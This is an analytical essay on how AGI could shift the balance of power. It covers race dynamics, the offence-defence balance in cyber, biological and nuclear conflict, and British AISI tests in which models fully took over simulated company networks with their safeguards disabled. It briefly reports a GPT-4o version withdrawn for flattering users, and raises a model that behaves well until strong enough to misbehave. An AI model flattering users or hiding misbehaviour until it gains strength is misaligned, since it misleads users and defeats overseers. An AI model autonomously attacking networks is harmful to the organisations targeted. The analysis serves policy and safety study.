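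China's capacity may matter more to the balance of power than its aims. If its government pursued only adoption while its companies stayed a few months behind the American frontier, its factories might be ready to use AGI soon after it arrived, as long as they had enough chips. A government that declared AGI its highest goal but couldn't get the chips would be worse placed. If Ding is right that China is weak at diffusion, its policy of putting adoption first is more a sign of a weakness Beijing wants to fix than of a strength.

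### States that lead in neither

Most countries lead in neither AI research nor adoption. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a scenario in which middle AI powers can never catch up. It also reports that American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. Because so much of the money is private, many governments would depend on a foreign company for access to AGI, as well as on the state that regulates that company.

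Suppose such a country starts with 10% of the joint output of three economies, and two AGI powers share the rest. If both powers grow at 30% a year and the country grows at 3%, its share falls to about 1% in ten years. If its growth rises to 30% after two years, it keeps about 6.5%. The country can avoid most of the fall without inventing AGI, but only if it gets access early and its economy can use the technology.

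Open-weight models give countries one source of access to AI. A CNAS expert observes that Chinese ones are becoming popular around the world as free alternatives to closed American systems. A country can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. But the developer might well stop publishing new versions once its models become strategically valuable. Open weights also help attackers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

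Some middle powers control technology that the leading states need to build AGI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. This gives the Dutch and Taiwanese governments influence while the great powers are still building AGI, but that influence could shrink if an AGI helped its owner replace these suppliers. Such states would do better to bargain early for guaranteed access to AGI and a say in its rules. CNAS gives the United States a reason to agree by recommending that it offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy and leaves them free to make their own choices.

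## Whether AGI would favour attack or defence

A state that produces twice as much as its rival may still be unable to conquer it, because attack can cost much more than defence. The offence-defence balance measures this difference. For conquest, Glaser and Kaufmann define it in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker has to spend 3 million dollars to defeat forces worth 1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

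AGI could shift this ratio in opposite directions in different kinds of conflict. An army that wants to take a city has to move soldiers over open ground under fire. A government that only wants to destroy the city needs one nuclear missile to get through, and a spy who wants its secrets may need one badly protected computer. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) therefore define a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. They also exclude the advantage of striking first, which some earlier writers had included. A country with excellent defences may still gain a lot by attacking first.

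A shift towards attack can sometimes leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is intermediate, because they then need large forces to deter an attack and any war is large. When attack is very easy, they do somewhat better than in the intermediate case, since wars are likely but tend to be short and do less damage. That last result depends on wars staying small, which would be a poor assumption for nuclear or biological weapons.

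### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the cost ratio can change simply because both sides spend more. Many definitions instead treat it as fixed by an era's technology, so that if 3 million dollars defeats 1 million, 6 million should defeat 2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap.

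They model a ground invasion in the same way. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points and the defender, who doesn't know which, spreads its army evenly. Only one unit of troops can usefully fight at a single point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it has to overcome. If both armies have one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, the attacker sends each unit to a different point and gets 1.2 units through in total. With four the total falls to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to destroy the one unit the attacker can use there.

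Extra effort on both sides can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". It arises, for example, when attackers can exploit gaps in a thin defence, but a defender can hold any point it fully covers and, with enough resources, can cover every point. The pattern matters for AI because software is easy to copy. Doubling an army takes years, but a government with enough chips could take only a day to double the number of AI systems it uses to search for weaknesses.

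### One hundred software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability $x$, independently of each other, and the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is

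$$100x(1-x)$$

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker finds | Defender has also found and fixed | Left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | 1 |

At $x = 0.1$, the attacker would have missed nine in ten of the flaws the defender finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla once argued on such grounds that searching for flaws hardly protects anyone. The model supports his conclusion when both sides are bad at finding flaws, but if both become very good, the defender fixes almost everything the attacker finds.

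The ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's follows the same curve. Suppose each flaw takes the same effort to find. If the defender has found 50 of 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to have, on average, one that the defender missed, so the defender has put in 25 times as much effort. The ratio is 9 to 1 when the defender has found either 10 flaws or 90.

Although the number of flaws left falls to nine at $x = 0.9$, an attacker often needs only one way in. The chance that at least one flaw remains is above 99.9% at $x = 0.9$ and still 63% at $x = 0.99$. Defenders can reduce the risk by building several layers. If an intruder has to get through three separate programs, each with 100 flaws and $x = 0.99$, the chance that all three have an opening falls to about 25%.

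### Unequal effort, slow repairs and new code

The two sides rarely search equally hard. If software has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds each with probability $a$ and the defender independently with probability $d$, the attacker finds on average $100a(1-d)$ flaws that the defender misses. That is 5 if $a$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.9, but 45 if the figures are reversed. The maker of a popular browser can probably outspend most criminals, while a hospital with an old custom-made booking system may have nobody looking for its flaws. The same AI could therefore make browsers safer and hospitals more vulnerable.

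The assumption of instant repair matters even more. Let $p$ be the share of the defender's discoveries that users have actually repaired by the time the attacker strikes. The attacker can then use

$$100x(1-px)$$

| Share repaired in time | $x = 0.1$ | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

If users repair half of the discovered flaws or fewer in time, the number of flaws that attackers can exploit never falls as both sides get better at searching. AGI could write a repair within minutes, but a factory might still have to test it and stop a production line to install it. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Whether AGI would eventually favour defence in cyberspace therefore depends at least as much on how quickly organisations install repairs as on how well AI finds flaws.

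Developers also keep adding flaws. If AI leads them to write twice as much code with the same rate of errors, every number in the tables doubles. But developers can search new code before anyone else has a copy, an advantage for defenders that the model leaves out. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive shift towards defence only if defenders come to find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

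Finally, the two sides may not search independently, especially if they use the same AI. If their discoveries have a correlation of $c$, the number of flaws left to the attacker is multiplied by $1 - c$. With $x = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.6, that number falls from 25 to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may well overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do. This would help defenders whose tools are as good as the attacker's, but it would not help them against a state whose secret AGI searched differently.

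### What the British cyber tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced the most detailed public record of how well AI systems attack networks. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model a target inside them. The table shows how many attempts achieved a complete takeover or an equivalent goal.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
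|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

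The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but a newer version could a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of ten attempts, against 3 of ten for the earlier version, but that is too few attempts to show that it was better at the task, since two equally good models could easily differ by that much.

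Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started connected to the network but without a password, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be surprising if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

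AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. It also underestimated the general trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

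These results show that AI has become much better at attack, but they can't show that the balance has moved, because AISI kept the defence fixed. In the flaw model, a rise in $a$ always helps the attacker if $d$ stays the same. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded. One Windows security feature was switched off, the software lacked the latest patches, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

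Other conditions could mean the results understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models might have done better with a human expert's help or a larger budget. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the test network's design, thinks many real networks may be less secure than the test network. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

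The low price of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts may matter more than the perfect score. An attacker could make a thousand similar attempts, each against a different real company, for about $168,000 in computing costs. If only 1% succeeded, the attacker would get into ten companies, while all thousand would have to pay for defence.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can try to shift the balance towards defence by deciding who gets a model first. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of defensive partners under the name Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the cost of the effort to secure important software at more than 100 million dollars. OpenAI likewise sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers.

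In the flaw model, suppose each side starts with a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw, which leaves the attacker with nine usable flaws. If a restricted model raises only the defender's chance to 0.5, the attacker has five. If attackers later get an equally good model, the number rises to 25, but it stays at five if defenders have reached 0.9 by then. AISI earlier estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind leading closed ones in hacking, so defenders may not have long. Even at 0.9, if organisations have repaired only half of the flaws defenders found, the attacker still has about 27 usable flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, which for many would be a large change.

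Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its release. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and the public versions of such models have safeguards. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These show that attackers use AI, but nobody has counted the attacks that AI helped to stop.

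A head start would also help defenders only if its owner wanted to help them. Governments collect zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, for their own operations. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz used four of them in Windows. A state that had AGI first might tell software makers about some flaws and keep others secret, repairing its own systems while leaving everyone else's vulnerable.

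### Biology: one trial and many unknowns

Making a biological weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge. The best evidence on how AI affects that skill comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from genetic material. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the rest could use only the internet.

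In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a written test of troubleshooting in virology, so good written answers from AI were not enough to make novices competent in the laboratory.

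The trial does not rule out a substantial effect, because the percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would have nearly doubled the completion rate.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those test results are a good reason for caution, but they don't show how likely the models are to provide that help. Both sources rely on evidence from before the stronger models of 2026, so they don't show how much those models would help a novice, let alone a trained biologist, or what an AGI could do if it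 designed the experiments and controlled the equipment.

Defenders against pathogens would benefit from AI too, but their responses, like software repairs, can be slow. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, yet American regulators did not authorise it until December. Nearly all of the delay came from testing and production. An AGI that designed vaccines instantly would save only those first few days unless it also sped up trials, manufacturing and distribution. Better ventilation and stockpiled protective equipment work without knowledge of the pathogen, so they would help even against one that an AGI had designed.

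### Why better weapons might not make conquest easy

On a battlefield, AGI could combine images from thousands of cameras, choose targets and direct fire faster than any human staff. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects this to favour the defender more than the attacker. To take territory, an army has to cross ground and expose itself, and better surveillance makes this more dangerous. Drones have already made it harder to advance in Ukraine. But they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from a less well-equipped opponent, so an early lead in using a technology can matter more than whether it generally favours attack or defence.

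Since the First World War, soldiers have survived accurate fire by spreading out, digging in and using woods and buildings as cover. An AGI can't aim at a target that its sensors don't detect, and if soldiers are so spread out that one shell can kill only two of them, the attacker needs more shells. Forces can also move at random. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, even the most intelligent AGI can't predict the route before the order goes out.

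Air gaps offer similar protection against hacking. A system has an air gap if no network connects it to the outside, so an attacker must reach it through a person or a physical object. This would limit an AGI but not necessarily stop it, since people can be careless or take bribes. Air gaps are also inconvenient for weapons that need to exchange information constantly, and an army that disconnected everything would fight slowly.

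Fearon adds that the fear of hidden intruders in their systems could make both sides more cautious, because neither could trust its equipment to work when needed. The danger is that one side gets ahead. If a state's AGI could find every intruder in its own systems and also disable the enemy's communications, that state could gain a great deal, at least for a short time. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

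Robots may be the best reason to doubt that defence would keep its advantage. Many of an attacker's losses are soldiers killed crossing open ground, and a government might not mind losing a hundred thousand cheap machines instead. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing drone swarms to help attackers at first. They think it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders could benefit later by filling the air around a target with their own drones.

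### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely risky. As long as AGI leaves this kind of deterrence intact, a state can't safely conquer a nuclear rival, even with an enormous economic lead. This is why much of the debate over a decisive strategic advantage concerns nuclear weapons.

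Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leader's advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He expected improved sensors to locate even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The paper that quotes him, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the power of a state that alone had superintelligence to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. These claims are about superintelligence, so they could be true even if the first AGI had no such power.

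Fearon replies that a disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Suppose the target has 200 weapons that could survive and retaliate, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 98% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

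The attacker would also have to know these probabilities, and Fearon thinks this is the harder part. Nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real submarines and crews of a nuclear power. An AGI could run millions of simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the defender's equipment and behaviour, which the defender has strong reason to conceal. The defender can also add cheap decoys, or hide submarines where those hunting them can't follow, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior.

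Missile defence has a different weakness. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple formula for missiles fired at a warship. If $A$ missiles face $D$ interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability $P$, and each missile that gets through hits its target with probability $Q$, the expected number of hits is

$$Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}$$

With two interceptors per missile, $P = 0.8$ and $Q = 1$, 4% of the missiles get through. That is an average of 0.4 hits from ten missiles but 40 from a thousand, so the attacker benefits if both sides grow in proportion. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would instead change the ratio of interceptors to missiles. With ten interceptors per missile, the formula predicts about 0.0001 hits from a thousand missiles, which would seem to be a perfect defence.

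But the formula assumes that interceptors fail independently, and a good countermeasure makes them fail together. If 1% of the thousand missiles carry a decoy or follow a path that defeats every interceptor, ten get through however many interceptors the factories build. A state can also attack without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

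Fearon argues convincingly that AGI would not let a cautious leader feel sure of escaping retaliation, but his case has three weaker points. First, an attack on command systems could reduce hundreds of separate tasks to one, because missiles don't leave their silos without an order. Fearon thinks stricter air gaps and paper codes would protect the orders and that any disruption would be temporary, but even a temporary disruption might last long enough for a conventional strike. Second, his countermeasures take time, which a state with a small or badly protected arsenal might not have. Third, he cites an argument by the RAND researcher Edward Geist that combining large amounts of uncertain sensor data may be computationally intractable. Intractability usually means that the hardest cases take too long to solve, but an attacker needs only a good enough answer to the case it faces.

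The countermeasures would also make the world more dangerous. Missiles that no longer need contact after launch can't be recalled, and bombs hidden in foreign cities could explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Deterrence could therefore survive AGI while the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion increased. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might also take dangerous steps.

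### Weapons for people whom nobody can deter

Fearon expects the greater danger to come from individuals and small groups. AGI could give many people the ability to make biological, chemical or perhaps radiological weapons, and he considers it obvious that some of them would try. He also fears propaganda tools that destroy the trust people need to act together. He presents this as a guess and does not estimate its probability.

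A small change in attackers' skill could greatly increase the number of successful attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would try to release a deadly pathogen in a given year. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the world can expect one successful attack about every twelve years. If AGI raises that chance to one in a hundred, the world can expect eight a year, even if most AGI users are harmless.

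Deterrence offers little protection here, since the attackers may have no territory to threaten and may not expect to survive. Producing and spreading enough of a chemical agent remains difficult even with AI advice, and is fairly easy to notice. A contagious pathogen is more dangerous because it spreads by itself. States share an interest in preventing such attacks, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But Fearon doubts that states could easily monitor a technology with so many beneficial uses.

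His view complicates decisions about releasing AI. In cyberspace, wide access to strong models can help defenders because thousands of organisations have flaws to find and repair. In biology, wide access might add more attackers than defenders. A single AGI could be capable in both fields, so its developer would have to separate the two capabilities reliably, choose its users carefully, or accept more risk in one field to reduce it in the other.

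### What present evidence can tell us about AGI

Findings about what present AI can do are the easiest to extend to AGI. If GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network that has no active defenders, an AGI probably could too. Failures are much less informative. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, and a newer version solved it within about a month. Likewise, the novices in the biology trial failed with the AI of mid-2025, which doesn't show that they would fail with later systems.

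Growth rates are also unreliable guides, and AISI's record suggests that forecasts based on them tend to underestimate progress. AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, then 4.7 months, and still underestimated the next models. Planners could reasonably prepare for faster progress than the latest trend implies, but they shouldn't assume that the trend will keep accelerating until AGI arrives.

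The flaw model's arithmetic applies to superhuman hackers as well as human ones, but it doesn't show where on the curve either side will be, or whether users will install repairs in time. Researchers can already measure how quickly each organisation repairs flaws, and how long it takes to test a vaccine or convert a factory. AGI might shorten all these delays, but present figures would at least show where its help would matter most.

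Nuclear deterrence is the case we can learn least about from current AI. No cyber range or laboratory trial can show whether a future system could find every submarine, and Fearon argues mainly from the difficulty of that task and the countermeasures available to the other side. This argument would be weaker if AGI gave one state a new capability faster than its rival could respond.

AISI could run a more informative cyber experiment with existing models by adding an AI defender to the same network, varying both sides' budgets, and recording how much the defender must spend to keep the attacker out. In April it said its future work would include networks with active monitoring and real-time response. Such tests would begin to measure the balance between attack and defence, and repeating them with each new generation of models would show which way it was shifting.

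## Competition between developers and between states before AGI

The safety of the first AGI will depend partly on what its developers skip to finish first. Race dynamics are the pressure to sacrifice safety or other values to beat a rival. Ordinary companies face this pressure too, but a company with the second-best product can usually still sell it and try again. If the first AGI gave its owner an irreversible lead, rivals might not get another chance.

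Dafoe connects racing with two kinds of catastrophe. A developer in a hurry may skimp on safety work, which plausibly takes time and money, and build a superhuman system that doesn't share human values. Competition could also do lasting damage without any such accident, if companies and governments keep giving up things they value to avoid losing wealth or power to others. Formal models of the race deal mainly with accidents of the first kind.

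### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

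Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth $1-e$ to the team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by $d$ (the paper writes $\Delta$). If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below $s-d$. Its AI would then work with a probability of about $s-d$, which is also the follower's expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

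$$s - d \le s(1-e), \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{d}{e}$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses $s = d/e$, or total safety if $d/e$ is more than 1.

If $d = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake only by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would gain it nothing because staying behind is also worth $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 from staying behind.

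### A larger prize and a shared disaster

Enmity, $e$, also rises when the loser gets less, so it needn't involve hatred. The gap is 0.2 throughout the table, and the only difference is what the loser receives if the winner's AI works.

| Loser's gain for every 10 billion dollars the winner gains | $e$ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
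| Nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The top row resembles a market in which two good products can both sell well. If AGI moves the competitors towards the bottom row, the same companies with the same gap in capability would take much greater risks. That shift depends largely on whether the first AGI gives a decisive advantage or rivals catch up within months. Competitors choose their safety levels before anyone knows which will happen, so their beliefs matter as much as the truth.

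A failed AGI project could also harm rival developers, whereas a dangerous car usually doesn't harm the carmaker's rivals. In the example with $e = 0.5$, suppose a failed project hurt only the team that built it. The follower would then get a payoff of 0.5 from staying behind, whether or not the leader's AI worked, and would overtake only if the leader's safety level rose above 0.7. The leader could choose 0.7, and the chance of failure would be 30%. When the disaster is shared, the chance is 60%, because a follower that stays behind is exposed to the leader's risk anyway and has less to lose by taking risks itself.

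However, a shared disaster also gives the follower a reason to want an agreement. If both teams promised total safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. If a failure harmed only the team that caused it, the follower would expect 0.5 with or without the agreement. But the follower could break its promise, choose a safety level just below 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8, so the leader would be foolish to sign unless it could check the follower's safety level.

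Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to examine another method, in which developers promise to share extreme profits. If the winner in the example gave the loser a tenth of its prize, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 40%. A company could make such a promise now, before anyone knows who will have to pay.

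### What the teams know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* states in its abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, but the body of the paper supports only part of this. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and $\mu$, so a high $\mu$ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

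| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 1$ | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| $\mu = 3$, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| $\mu = 3$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. But when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, teams that know both are safer than teams that know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak, whereas a leader that can see it is far ahead can take fewer.

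Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies now know much more about one another because they publish benchmark results for each new model, although they can keep their best models private. Returning to ignorance isn't a realistic policy, so it is more useful to ask whether rivals can see and respond to what the others do, which Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't allow.

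### Rounds, inspectors and safety that pays

In the model, each team makes one choice and cannot revise it, precautions only slow teams down, and no regulator can intervene. Each of these assumptions makes the race look worse than it might be.

Safety can help performance. A participant in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion that Armstrong joined, suggested that developers may have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work well in the real world. An agent that ignores its limits is a poor product. If precautions lowered the teams' scores by only half as much, the leader in the example could reach a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. The link between safety and performance helps least with failures that customers never see, such as when a model behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave.

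*To regulate or not* (2019) examines regulation with a model in which teams share a market over many rounds in proportion to their speed. Careless teams are faster, but in any round they may be caught and earn nothing. Suppose two teams share a market worth 10 per round, safety costs 1, and a careless team is twice as fast as a careful one. If both are careful, each earns 4 per round. A careless team facing a careful one earns 6.7 if it isn't caught, so carelessness earns less on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 40%. This calculation leaves out any prize for winning the whole race. If that prize were worth a thousand rounds of sales, losing one round's income would hardly matter.

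Repeated competition can also settle into more than one pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates which patterns are stable when two teams are each either always careful or always careless. Only mutual carelessness is stable when the maximum disaster risk is below about 51.5%, and only mutual care is stable when it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, both are stable, and a team's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The thresholds follow from the experiment's payoffs and aren't estimates for AGI.

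In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model that is closer to the present situation. Two firms can change their speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they restrain themselves, and a leader goes only a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist.

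The model also gives the point at which restraint becomes better for two firms that start level with each other and with safety research. Let $G$ be the yearly growth of their profits if both race, and let safety research advance at a fraction $g$ of full speed. Keeping pace with safety research reduces profit growth to $gG$. Both firms do better by holding back if the yearly hazard of disaster from racing, averaged over time in a suitable way, is at least

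$$(1-g)\,G$$

If $G$ is 10% and $g$ is one half, this is 5% a year, or about a 40% chance of disaster over a decade. Firms that care only about profit would race at any lower risk, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety research helps too, but racing could remain an equilibrium even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could.

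Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two models concern different uses of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is, then each makes a single choice and cannot respond to the other's. A leader has more reason to gamble if it learns the gap is narrow, and can relax if it learns the gap is wide. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when they see a rival doing so, and this threat helps keep both slow. For AGI, openness should therefore help if rivals have time to respond, but may not if a lead of a few weeks is enough to win.

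### Would a faster race be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals' systems are or what their rivals intend. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens another that can't tell whether the arms are for defence or attack. Observers can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

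Kreps concludes that a fast and fairly open advance to AGI could be more stable than a slow and secretive one. She also expects AGI itself to improve stability. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides had similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the problem is speed. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers used to have months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of this change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release. His counterexample is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI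 had to withdraw because it flattered its users. He also cites an earlier RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from being able to stop skilled government hackers.

This evidence shows that companies released models with faults they could have found, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, since a monopolist might also have been careless. The companies' own policies are better evidence of that effect, because they openly make safety depend on what rivals do.

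Kreps and Brundage also expect AGI on very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His prediction that AI would be superhuman at almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025 was too early, since OpenAI's leading model still did badly on a software engineering benchmark in late 2026. But if he is even roughly right about AGI, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it.

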